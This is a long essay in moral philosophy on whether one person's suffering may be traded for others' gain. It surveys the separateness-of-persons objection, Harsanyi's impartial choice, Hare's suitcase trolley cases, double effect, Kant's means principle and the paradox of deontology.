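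Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that when we use a person for somebody else's benefit, we ignore the fact that "his is the only life he has". Healthy teeth next year make up for drilling today because I will be the one who has them. Someone who suffers so that strangers can enjoy themselves gets no such compensation. Nozick concludes that there is "no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" (quoted in SuperSummary), and he thought this was why individuals have rights that limit what others may do to them.

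Another American philosopher, Thomas Nagel, thought we should look at each possible result from the point of view of everyone it affects, and choose the one that is least unacceptable to the person who has most reason to object to it. In the base case, refusing leaves nobody worse off by more than one unit, while going ahead leaves one person worse off by 100, so under Nagel's method we should refuse.

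In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) defend utilitarianism by pointing out that many arguments for it do not treat society as one big person, so Rawls's diagnosis fits at most one route to the theory. They also reply to Nozick that everybody in need has only one life too. A utilitarian who asks someone to make a sacrifice accepts that the beneficiaries are other people, but denies that this gives anyone a veto. Most people agree with him about taxes, since they think the state may tax the rich to help the poor without paying the rich back. Rawls's own theory of justice often requires such sacrifices from wealthy people.

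This reply works against Nozick's claim that no such sacrifice is ever justified, although Nozick was willing to condemn redistributive taxes. It is less useful for defending the base case, because a taxpayer loses some comfort, and many people who vote for the tax would not vote to torture the taxpayer for the same total gain.

Nagel himself rejected Nozick's version of the objection, which was that there is no "social entity" that makes a sacrifice for the sake of its own later good. In *Libertarianism Without Foundations* (1981), Nagel called this entity a "silly idea" that nobody needs. He wrote that to make sense of compensation between people, we only have to believe, for example, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to receive it. We can therefore accept that people are separate and still compare their gains and losses. In *Consequentialism, the separateness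 of persons, and aggregation* (2020), Brink similarly thinks that the separateness of persons raises the question of when we may add up claims but doesn't answer it. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to consequentialists who count a fair distribution as good in itself.

Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine a consequentialist, Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Because total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell and Meissner agree that something is wrong with Connie, but they think utilitarianism does not commit her to this indifference. A utilitarian could care about each person for their own sake and feel torn. Similarly, an art lover may smother a fire with one painting to save five others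 and still mourn the one she used.

In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* (2025), Chappell compares Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds a person who is worse off. Amy's concern for each person adds up, so five deaths trouble her more than one. Chappell thinks Amy is the one who values people separately. He is right that Jim is a poor model of concern, but a deontologist can have all of Amy's wishes and still refuse to torture one person to fulfil more of them, since she may think that the torture would produce a better outcome but is forbidden. In *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons* (2024), Fischer argues that the usual versions of the objection target parts of consequentialism that its supporters can amend.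 She bases her own version on the way consequentialists determine how to act.

### Is a later self another person?

Someone might instead deny that the boundary between lives is as deep as Rawls and Nozick assumed. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. These connections can be weak. The forty-year-old who benefits from the leukaemia treatment will remember almost nothing of being two and share few of the child's beliefs or wishes.

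Parfit considered whether to impose a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people think the first is fairer. The two cases differ less if the adult is only loosely connected to the child, and Parfit thought this gave some support to utilitarians, who see no difference between them. *Natural Separateness* (2009) replies that the separateness of persons can matter morally even if it is metaphysically shallow. And if the child and the adult are almost like two people, perhaps we should be more reluctant to make the child suffer for the adult, rather than less reluctant to make one sibling suffer for another.

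Caspar Hare (2009), in *The ethics of morphing*, defends trade-offs between lives with a different argument, using sequences of possible situations in which one person changes smoothly into another. Roughly, if a large gain makes up for a small cost when one person has both, and no tiny change in who has the gain can spoil the trade, then the trade should still be good at the end of the sequence, where the gain belongs to somebody else. Critics can reply that many tiny changes may together spoil the trade even if no single one does, just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does.

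### Compensation within a life but not between lives

The British psychologist Richard Ryder thought that good in an individual's life could compensate for suffering in that same life, but not for suffering in another's. According to Vinding's *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering* (2020), Ryder held that it is always wrong to cause pain to one individual merely to increase another's pleasure. He also thought our main concern should always be for whoever is suffering most. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took a similar position in his 2016 article *My orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony*.

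Ryder would accept causing someone pain for their own net gain in pleasure, whereas Shiffrin would object to doing so without consent. Ryder's concern for the greatest sufferer also seems to allow causing one person mild pain to relieve another's agony. But he rules out causing some to suffer for the pleasure of others, as in the base case.

Leuven and Visak, two critics of Ryder, described a population whose members are neither suffering nor particularly happy. If we caused one person mild and brief suffering, everybody else's life would become blissful, and that person would then return to his usual level. Ryder has to reject this. Vinding offers several answers. One is that Leuven and Visak's wording makes the neutral people sound troubled, and their case weakens if we imagine them as perfectly untroubled. Another is to allow the act because people who want blissful lives and do not get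 them have a frustrated desire, which is itself bad and should be relieved. A defender of Ryder can also accept that we should not cause the suffering.

I doubt many people could accept it if the suffering were a stubbed toe and the others numbered a million. Vinding's first answer does not help much there, because an untroubled person can still have a lot to gain. The case leaves Ryder with stronger grounds for opposing severe suffering than mild suffering, but his rule does not distinguish between them.

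### Agreeing before the draw

Utilitarians have another way to answer the point about compensation. Perhaps a person who loses in the end received something earlier, namely a good chance of winning. Suppose an act will give 20 units of happiness to each of nine people and put a tenth through 100 units of suffering, and a random draw will decide who the tenth is. Before the draw, each person can expect

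(9 × 20 − 100) / 10 = +8.

If all ten care only about their own expected well-being, all ten will vote for the act, even though one of them will be at −100 after the draw.

The economist John Harsanyi built a general argument for utilitarianism on this kind of choice in papers of 1953 and 1955. A moral judgement should be impartial, he thought, and a person judges impartially if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. If there are *n* people and their levels of well-being are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, his expected well-being is

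(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

A rational person maximizes this average. When the number of people is fixed, the choice with the highest average also has the highest total, so the impartial person chooses exactly as a utilitarian would. In the base case there are 1,001 people, and each can expect about +0.9. The sufferer's complaint that nothing makes up for the pain would then be like a gambler's complaint about losing a fair bet he was glad to make.

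Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, but he expected a different choice. He thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and would not gamble with their whole lives for gains they could do without. They would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would leave all ten people at zero rather than take the ten-person gamble. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody can live by such a rule. A New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn it down if it meant flying there, because the plane might crash. This is a good objection to looking only at the worst result, but it doesn't show that people must be indifferent to risk. Someone could take the flight to Chicago and still refuse a one-in-ten chance of agony.

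Harsanyi has an answer to that too, but it changes the numbers. In his theory, the gambles a rational person would accept determine the size of *u*. Suppose she would accept at most a one-in-twenty risk of the agony for a gain of 20. The expected gain and loss must balance at that risk, so the agony counts for 19 × 20 = 380 units, not 100. The expected result of the ten-person gamble is then (180 − 380) / 10 = −20, and she votes against it. We can keep the rule that everyone should maximize expected *u*, but only if we stop assuming that *u* measures how much happiness or suffering a person feels. Amartya Sen and John Weymark made this objection to Harsanyi. It matters for the base case, where 100 was supposed to be an amount of suffering.

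A real draw also differs from an imagined one. If ten people agree to a real draw, the loser consented and had a chance of gaining. We might still think he should be allowed to back out when the pain begins, but he cannot complain that nobody asked him. If we pick a particular woman and make her suffer for nine others, she never had a chance of being one of the nine. Even if she would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance, she made no promise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said that hypothetical contracts are not contracts at all. Harsanyi could answer that he meant the imagined choice only as a way of being impartial, not as a promise. That is reasonable, but it means the sufferer still gets nothing in return for the suffering.

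### People in suitcases

Caspar Hare gives an example in which the ignorance is real. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), he argues that we should do whatever is expected to be best for everybody, even when this breaks a deontological constraint. Pleasant's *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem* describes Hare's example. Six of your friends are inside closed suitcases. One suitcase is on a footbridge beside you, and five are on the track below, where a trolley is about to hit them. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the friend inside and stop the trolley. Neither you nor your friends know who is where.

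If you do nothing, each friend has a 5/6 chance of dying. If you push, that chance falls to 1/6. Each would presumably ask you to push if you could phone all six. Yet pushing would be the same act as in the ordinary footbridge case, where most people think you must not push.

Hare's main argument, which does not depend on the phone calls, is that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts can add up to an act that affects a group. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with three people, A, B and C, each in a suitcase. One is on the bridge and two are on the track. Beside them is a second track with its own trolley and three suitcases of sand in the same arrangement. Pressing button *a* swaps A's suitcase with the sand in the matching place, then topples whatever is on the second bridge, which stops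 the second trolley. This lowers A's probability of death from 2/3 to 1/3, because A now dies only if A was on the bridge. Nothing changes for B or C. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for them.

It seems right to press *a*, since this helps A and hurts nobody else in expectation. By the same reasoning, you should then press *b* and *c*. After all three presses, everyone is on the second track, the person on the bridge has fallen to their death, and the other two are alive. So three presses that each seemed right lead to an outcome that many deontologists say you may not bring about with one push.

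A deontologist can answer that we should judge the three presses as one plan. This is a natural way to think about plans, but it means she must refuse to help C only because she has already helped A and B, even though helping C would make no one else worse off. Her rankings also go in a circle. Pressing three buttons is better than pressing two, two is better than one, and one is better than none, but pressing none is better than pressing three.

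### When the suitcase opens

Some deontologists agree with Hare that you may push while nobody knows who is where, but think you may not push a person you can see. Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, calls this combination ex-ante deontology and tries to show that it is unstable. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells his cases.

Suppose the suitcase on the bridge is so heavy that pushing it off takes an hour, and after half an hour the person pushing it will see who is inside. The ex-ante deontologist starts to push, because pushing is better for all three in expectation. Half an hour later she sees that A is inside. Continuing would now certainly kill A, so she stops. A is mildly traumatized, the trolley kills B and C, and she has made things worse for A and better for nobody. She could have predicted this before she began.

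She might decide not to start, knowing that she would stop. But Kowalczyk also describes a case in which the trolley will not arrive until 13:15 and everyone will look out of their suitcases by 13:00. She can drop the suitcase at 12:00 or just as easily at 13:00. If she drops it at 12:00, the two survivors will hear an extra hour of screaming. She knows that by 13:00 she will see the victim and refuse, so she drops it at 12:00, although dropping it at 13:00 would have been better for the survivors.

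Or she could make a plan at 12:00 and keep to it at 13:00, even after she sees the victim's face. She then has to accept that her past ignorance can permit her to kill someone she can now see. If she foresaw thirty years ago that she would stand on this bridge with these three people, it would matter whether she also foresaw who would be where. She would also be less confident in the ordinary footbridge verdict, because there may well have been an earlier time when pushing was in everybody's interest.

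Knowing who someone is also comes in degrees. Hare imagined seeing a red, fleshy ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. Seeing the ear alone hardly seems enough to make pushing wrong, and it is hard to say how much more of the person you would have to see. An ex-ante deontologist has a strong reason to avoid finding out who the person is. She might keep her eyes closed as she runs at the man on the bridge, but that can hardly make killing him more acceptable.

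### What deontologists can reply

Pleasant rejects the argument from consent. Instead of phoning all six people, you could speak to the person in the suitcase on the bridge and tell him that he is the one who would fall. Most people would then say no. Pleasant holds that consent is informed only if the person asking for it uses the method that gives the other person the most information. He compares the case to a doctor with five patients who need the same operation. The operation always succeeds, except that one patient has a genetic disorder that lowers the chance to 75 percent. The doctor has forgotten which patient it is and tells all five only that one of them has the disorder. Each patient calculates an average chance of success of 95 percent and accepts, but the doctor could have looked at the records.

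The comparison is persuasive, and it shows how the suitcases differ from vaccination, where nobody can find out in advance who will have a bad reaction. But Pleasant accepts that the rule has a limit, since consent over the phone would be enough if there were no way of speaking to the person on the bridge. He also grants that he has not refuted Hare's main argument, which relies on what is good for people rather than on what they say.

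Kieran Setiya defends the change of verdict in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020). He argues that not knowing who will die makes a difference to the ethics of killing, because it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere knowledge that such reasons exist. You know only that somebody in the suitcase has a life to lose until it opens and you are facing A. His view makes sense of someone who starts to push and then cannot go on, but it doesn't help A, whom she has frightened for nothing.

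On LessWrong, a reader of *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* objected that the post missed the point of deontology, which he sees as keeping commitments so that people can trust each other, and guarding against one's own biased reasoning. These are good reasons to have rules, but a consequentialist can accept both, as Smart and R. M. Hare did. These reasons do not explain why it would be wrong to push if neither trust nor bias were at stake.

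The simplest reply is to refuse to push in either case. Kowalczyk calls people who take this view ex-post deontologists. They hold that there is a particular person in the suitcase on the bridge, whether or not anyone knows who it is, and that killing that person to stop a trolley is wrong. Their verdict therefore stays the same when the suitcase is opened. But they must refuse something that all six friends would beg for, and they must explain where Hare's sequence of buttons goes wrong. Kowalczyk concludes that deontologists, not consequentialists, fail to take individual people seriously.

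*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* adds another case meant to challenge deontologists. Ten people are in a coma, and nine of them have a fatal disease. A medicine will cure the nine but kill the tenth, who doesn't have the disease, and the doctor cannot tell which patient that is. The post argues that the doctor should surely give it to all ten, and that it is hard to see how this differs from pushing the suitcase. But deontologists have long cared about a difference between the two cases. The medicine would cure the nine just as well if the tenth patient were not there, whereas the trolley will not stop unless somebody's body is in its way.

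## Why do deontologists object to using someone's suffering as a means?

In the switch, footbridge and organ cases, one person dies and five live. Most people think causing the death is permissible in the switch case but not in the other two. If they are right, something other than the number of deaths and survivors explains the difference. The same factor may also determine whether it is permissible, in the base case, to make one person suffer so that a thousand people each gain a little.

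The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) compared the search for an explanation to a detective's effort to find out who committed a killing and how. Some philosophers think it matters who acts, and in particular whether that person would otherwise have killed the five. Others look at how the victim comes to die. Nobody has found an explanation that fits everyone's verdict on every case.

### Doing harm and allowing it

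Foot distinguished negative duties (not to injure people) from positive duties (to help them), and thought negative duties were usually stricter. She thought there was surely something wrong with us for allowing people in poor countries to die of hunger, but nobody thinks this is the same as sending them poisoned food.

By allowing a harm, she mainly meant failing to stop a sequence of events already under way. This is different from doing nothing. An actor who fails to turn up does nothing, but he spoils the performance rather than allowing it to go wrong.

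Foot's tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The surgeon can avoid injuring anyone by leaving the young man alone. He then fails to help five people, but his duty to help them is weaker than his duty not to cut up the young man. Foot thought the number of people matters when the only choice is whom to help, so a doctor whose supply of a scarce drug could save either one patient or five should save the five.

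Thomson's bystander is a problem for this explanation because he isn't driving the trolley. He lets five people die if he leaves the switch alone, but kills one if he throws it. Under Foot's distinction, he is in the same position as the surgeon, so he should leave the switch alone. In 1985 Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it, so she rejected the claim that killing one is worse than letting five die.

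Foot herself raised another awkward case, in which we let a beggar starve because medical researchers need bodies. We have only allowed him to die, but this seems about as bad as killing him. Foot suggested that we are inclined to see it as a breach of a negative duty. That gives the right verdict, but it makes the line between injuring and not helping depend on why we want him dead.

### Thomson changes her mind

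In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Simkulet's *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) describes her reasoning. The bystander may decline to die for five strangers, since morality does not demand that much. But if he declines, it would be indecent to turn the trolley onto the workman, because he would be forcing someone else to make a sacrifice he was unwilling to make himself.

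Thomson thought that this also applies to the original bystander, who cannot sacrifice himself. If he throws the switch, he does a good deed and makes a stranger give up his life for it. She concluded that he must leave the switch alone. The driver may still turn the trolley, because he will kill five people if he doesn't. Foot's distinction explains all the cases after all.

The step from three options to two is the weak part of Thomson's argument. A workman who dies when the bystander could have taken his place can complain that the bystander should have sacrificed himself instead, but he can't say that to a bystander who had only two options. A bystander who really would have turned the trolley onto himself if he could also seems not to be acting indecently, although he still doesn't know whether the workman would make the same sacrifice. Most people still think the bystander may throw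 the switch, so Thomson has to say that they haven't thought about it enough.

### Double effect

Foot's article was mainly about the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of something good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic writers later turned this into four conditions:

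1. The act itself must be good or at least neutral. Throwing a switch is neutral.
2. The agent must not want the bad effect, and must avoid it if there is another way of getting the good one. The bystander would be glad if the workman jumped clear.
3. The good effect must not come about through the bad one. At the switch, the five are safe once the trolley leaves their track, whether or not it hits anybody. On the bridge, they are safe only because it hits the man.
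4. The good must be large enough to make up for the harm. Saving five lives at the cost of one passes. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine does not.

Under the fourth condition, people can't excuse a harm just because they didn't intend it. Foot mentioned merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They didn't want anyone to die, but they were still murderers, because earning a living can't justify killing their customers. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or burden to reduce it.

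The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine permits the tactical bombing if the military gain is proportionate, but it forbids the terror bombing. Catholic tradition makes the ban on intentionally killing the innocent absolute, while a secular version can hold that intended harm only needs a stronger justification than foreseen harm does.

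The doctrine depends on separating a means from its side effects, which is difficult. Foot imagined a party of cave explorers whose fat leader gets stuck in the only exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others could clear the exit with a stick of dynamite and say that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death, but nobody would accept this. A defender of the doctrine can answer that the death is too close to the explosion to be a separate effect, but must then say how close an effect has to be to count as part of the means. The same problem arises in the footbridge case. Whoever pushes the man needs a heavy body in front of the trolley, and the plan would still work if he survived with a few bruises. Even the terror bomber, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out, needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

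The doctrine also seems to permit too much. Foot imagined a hospital where doctors can save five patients only by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they can't move. His death doesn't help save the five, so it is a side effect, and five people live while one dies. The case meets all four of the doctrine's conditions, but Foot and Thomson both thought the doctors must not make the gas.

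Some evidence suggests that our moral verdicts affect what we call intentional, rather than the reverse. Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who steers a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. The workman plays no part in this person's plan or in the ordinary bystander's, so anyone inclined to say that only the first person intended his death is basing that description on a moral verdict.

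### Involving someone in a plan

The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to keep the doctrine without having to decide what counts as too close. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), he distinguished two ways of harming people. In direct agency, the victims are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. In indirect agency, either the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to their harm.

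Harm can be direct even if the agent did not want anyone to die. The man on the bridge is harmed directly, because the pusher uses him to stop the trolley and he dies as a result. The workman on the side track is harmed indirectly. Quinn thought that direct harm isn't always wrong but needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect harm does, because the agent makes the offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

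*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) offers a counterexample to Quinn's definition of direct agency. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library so he can ask her for a date, but Sam is sitting there. Jack makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse to get Sam to leave, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose and wronged him by deceiving him, and Sam has died as a result. The case fits Quinn's definition, even though Jack only wanted Sam to leave.

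Quinn might reply that the harm must come from the exact aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack, which was Sam's absence from the library. But that reply would also excuse the terror bomber, because the useful thing about her victims was that they seemed dead. Fischer and colleagues concluded that Quinn still needs a theory of closeness.

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer a better repair in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*. They apply the doctrine only when the agent foresees the harm, the good requires someone to be harmed, and no lesser harm would do. Jack did not foresee that Sam would die, so the doctrine does not apply to his case. The hospital fumes remain a difficulty, because the sixth patient plays no part in the doctors' plan. Anyone who accepts Quinn's distinction needs another reason why the doctors must not make the gas, and Foot's rule against injuring one person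 to help others is an obvious candidate.

### Kant and the loop

The idea that people are not available for our purposes goes back to Immanuel Kant. One version of his supreme moral principle, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always as an end and never as a means only". The word "only" means that the formula does not forbid every use of a person. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to this and has purposes of his own. A passenger who forced him to drive at gunpoint would be treating him as a mere means.

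Under the means principle, which many deontologists take from Kant, it is wrong to harm people without their consent as a means to a good end, even when the good would justify the same harm as a side effect. This fits the three standard cases, since the surgeon needs the young man's organs and the pusher needs the heavy man's body, but the bystander at the switch does not need the workman. Consent also explains why a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, but a comrade may not push him onto it.

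Thomson challenged this explanation with the loop case, in which the side track curves back and rejoins the main track. A trolley turned onto it would come back and kill the five from the other side if the one man on the side track weren't heavy enough to stop it. Turning the trolley saves the five only because he is there, so the bystander who turns it uses him just as the surgeon would use the young man. But Thomson thought that an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference, and that the bystander may turn the trolley in this case too. If she is right, using a person is not what makes the surgeon's act wrong.

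Defenders of the means principle can reject Thomson's verdict, and some of the people she asked were uneasy about the loop. The extra track also makes more difference than it seems to. In the original case, anybody would turn the trolley if the side track were empty. In the loop case, turning it onto an empty track would be pointless because it would come round and kill the five anyway, so turning it is worthwhile only because the man's body would stop the trolley.

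Kamm offers a subtler defence, comparing the loop to giving a party. The host wants to have fun but doesn't want to clean up alone. She holds the party only because she expects her grateful guests to help, but she doesn't hold it *in order to* make them grateful. In the same way, the bystander turns the trolley to remove the threat that the five face from the front. This creates a new threat from behind, and he goes ahead only because he expects the trolley to hit the man and stop. On Kamm's view, the bystander acts *because* the man will be hit, but does not aim at his being hit. Her distinction is real, but it is doubtful whether it justifies treating the loop differently from the bridge. The man on the loop would find it hard to see how it makes his position better than that of the man on the bridge.

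### Moving a threat

Thomson's own explanation in 1985 appealed to rights. She accepted that both the surgeon and the bystander infringe their victim's right to life, but argued that two facts could justify the bystander. First, he saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead. Second, diverting the threat does not itself infringe anyone's rights, since steering a trolley onto an empty track would wrong nobody. Toppling a man off a bridge, however, wrongs him even if he lands unhurt.

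Thomson tested the first fact with two more versions of the hospital case. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the mechanism that would hold it up releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thought we must not use it, because the fumes would be a new threat. In the other, lethal fumes from a neighbouring building are drifting towards five patients, and we can deflect them towards one. She thought we may do this, under what she called a "distributive exemption" for burdens that will fall on somebody whatever we do. She admitted she did not know why only these burdens should be exempt.

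Kamm tries to explain this objection with her principle of permissible harm. Roughly, an act that causes a lesser harm to some people for a greater good to others may be permissible if the good itself causes the harm, or if the harm comes from something that, in the circumstances, simply amounts to the good. It is not permissible if the harm comes from a mere means to the good, or if the harm is itself a means. When the trolley leaves the main track, its moving away from the five amounts to their being safe, rather than causing them to be safe later, so the death that results from its moving away is permissible. Now suppose we can stop the trolley only with a bomb whose fragments will kill a passer-by. The bomb is a mere means of saving the five, and it causes the death, so we may not use it.

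The principle forbids using the gas in Foot's hospital case for the same reason. But suppose the gas is harmless, and the five patients, once cured, breathe so well that they shift the air in the building and blow germs towards the sixth, who dies. Kamm thinks we may cure the five, because the death is then caused by the good itself, their recovery.

Kamm also has a case that Thomson's exemption doesn't cover. The five are sitting on a huge turntable in the trolley's path. We can't move the trolley, but we can swing the turntable out of its way, which will start a rockslide that kills one person. The rockslide is a new threat, not a redirection of the original one. Kamm thinks we may still turn the table, because moving the five out of the way is itself saving them.

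Kamm's principle fits more cases than its rivals, but it is complicated, and it is hard to see why the distinction it draws should matter so much. She answers that when harm results from other people's good, they have taken the victim's place, whereas a victim who dies from a mere means to their good is subordinated to them. A critic can reply that the passer-by killed by the bomb and the person killed by the rockslide both die so that the same five can live, and that neither had any part in the plan.

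### Does it matter what the agent intends?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks all explanations in terms of intention are mistaken. Suppose an air force is permitted to bomb a munitions factory even though some civilians will die. The only available pilot hates the civilians and is looking forward to killing them. His attitude is vile, but it would be strange for the commander to cancel a justified raid because of it.

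Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, distinguished using a moral principle to guide an action before we perform it from using it afterwards to appraise how somebody decided to act. The pilot decided badly, but it doesn't follow that the raid was wrong. According to the abstract that Scanlon and Dancy share, wrong acts of this kind are wrong because the benefit does not justify an exception to the prohibition on killing.

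Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) applies this to the two bombers. In war, people may sometimes use deadly force that would normally be forbidden, but only for certain purposes, such as destroying the enemy's military power, and not to frighten civilians into demanding peace. A terror raid is therefore wrong whatever the pilot intends, and a tactical raid can be right even if the pilot has bad intentions. Scanlon still thinks that intentions matter for other purposes. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) notes that *Moral Dimensions*, the book in which Scanlon developed the argument, also includes a theory of blame.

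Defenders of double effect can concede the point about the pilot's feelings. They object to the role that the plan gives the victims, which we can identify without knowing anyone's state of mind. The terror raid works by killing civilians, whoever flies the plane. This version also avoids an objection that Reibetanz (1998) raised against Quinn in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*. She argued that people can perform some apparently permissible acts for the very reasons that Quinn found offensive, so if those reasons made an act wrong, these acts would be wrong too. For example, a pilot who regards civilians as his to dispose of might bomb the factory. But if the wrong lies in the role that the plan gives the civilians, his raid is permissible, since its success doesn't depend on them.

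Scanlon can ask why the victim's role matters. But a critic can ask him why destroying a factory justifies an exception to the ban on killing when weakening the enemy's morale, which might shorten the war, does not. That question is hard to answer without mentioning that the plan to weaken morale works through the civilians' deaths.

### The paradox of deontology

Deontologists who think it is wrong to torture someone as a means forbid it even when torturing one person would prevent five other tortures. This can seem puzzling, because people who think torture so terrible would naturally want as little of it as possible. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the same pattern with injuries, lies and killings.

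Consequentialists can press this point without mentioning happiness. Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which we should minimize the number of rights violations and would therefore have to carry out the torture. Bruns (2021) distinguishes several versions of the puzzle by whether they concern what we should care about, aim at, prefer or value.

One answer comes from agent-centred theories, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat morality as intensely personal and make each of us responsible for our own conduct. A father has a duty to feed his own children, not to maximize the number of well-fed children, and he doesn't fail in it when other fathers neglect theirs. In the same way, I have a duty not to torture, but no duty to minimize torture.

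This explains the structure, but it can seem self-indulgent. A woman who lets five people be tortured to avoid doing wrong herself appears to care more about her own innocence than about the five. The theory is also hard to square with Thomson's case of the surgeon who poisoned his own patients. Operating would leave him with a cleaner record, yet it still seems wrong. The theory has to add that constraints apply to what the agent does now, and Thomson herself asked why the present tense should matter so much.

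Another answer is that the sixth person has a right not to be tortured for others' benefit, and he keeps it even when five other people are in danger. The five have a right that their torturers leave them alone, but this doesn't entitle them to have someone else torture him to rescue them. Kamm and Nagel added that constraints give everyone a higher status. If we may torture one person to prevent five tortures, then others may torture anyone, including the five, when doing so would prevent more torture. If a constraint forbids this, everyone is inviolable, even if more violations happen as a result.

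Being inviolable is little comfort to five people who are being tortured. People would also have a higher status, in another sense, if others had to do whatever it took to save them. Deontologists need to explain why being safe from use matters more than being worth rescuing by any means.

### Five killings, one killing and six killings

If constraints come from the victim, they should matter to bystanders as well as to the agent. Setiya accepts this and, as Chappell explains in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), holds that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should generally not want anybody else to do it either. For example, a bystander should hope that nobody kills one person to save five, even though the five will then die. Setiya has suggested that consequentialists could accept constraints by ranking outcomes in this way. *Setiya on Consequentialism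 and Constraints* (2021) replies that his proposal fails to capture some features of constraints.

Chappell calls Setiya's kind of view robust deontology. On the rival view, quiet deontology, a constraint gives a reason only to the agent, and everyone else may hope that the agent breaks it whenever this would do more good. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a summary of a longer paper, he argues that the robust view is inconsistent. Five murderers are about to kill five people, and a sixth person, Protagonist, can choose whether to kill someone else. Chappell compares four outcomes:

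- *Five Killings*: Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: Protagonist kills one person as a means of stopping the murders, and succeeds.
- *Failed Prevention*: Protagonist kills one person for the same reason, but the five murders happen anyway.
- *Six Killings*: Protagonist kills one person for no good reason, and the five murders happen too.

We can score outcomes by how strongly a decent bystander should prefer them, with one more ordinary murder lowering the score by 1. If *Five Killings* scores 0, then *Six Killings*, which adds one ordinary murder, scores −1. Robust deontologists prefer *Five Killings* to *One Killing to Prevent Five*, which must therefore score below 0. *Failed Prevention* can't be worse than *Six Killings*, since the same six people die and Protagonist at least meant well, so it scores at least −1.

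*One Killing to Prevent Five* and *Failed Prevention* are therefore less than 1 apart. But once Protagonist has killed his victim, the only difference between them is whether five more people are murdered. Those five murders must matter more than one ordinary murder, so the gap must be greater than 1. The four rankings therefore cannot all be true. Chappell shows that the argument still works if deontologists permit, rather than require, bystanders to prefer *Five Killings*.

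Setiya defends his ranking by saying that when only a wrongful killing can save the five, their situation is already as bad as if they were certain to die. The killing then makes things worse, even if it saves them. He accepts that a bystander should prefer even two ordinary murders to *One Killing to Prevent Five*. Chappell replies that, on this view, it hardly matters whether the five live or die once Protagonist has acted, which the five would be entitled to dispute.

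A deontologist could also refuse to put all four outcomes on one scale. Before Protagonist acts, his victim can object to being killed, and this is a reason to hope that Protagonist does nothing. Afterwards nobody can spare the victim, and the only question is whether five other people live. On this view, preferences before and after the killing concern different questions, so their strengths needn't add up. This is probably the most promising reply, but a deontologist who gives it can't say how good or bad the outcomes are overall in a way that guides all her preferences. Chappell designed his premises to be about whole outcomes, so the deontologist has to say which of them she rejects.

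Deontologists can instead retreat to the quiet view, on which Protagonist must not kill but everyone watching may hope that he does. Chappell finds this absurd, since it would mean that we should want other people to do wrong. A deontologist who sincerely tried to convert others would be working to make the world worse by her own standards. A commenter on Chappell's Effective Altruism Forum summary replied that quiet deontologists can have good reasons to preach deontology, because real cases in which breaking a constraint does more good are rare. Chappell broadly agreed. Quiet deontologists would then recommend their theory for much the same reason that Hare's utilitarians recommend common morality.

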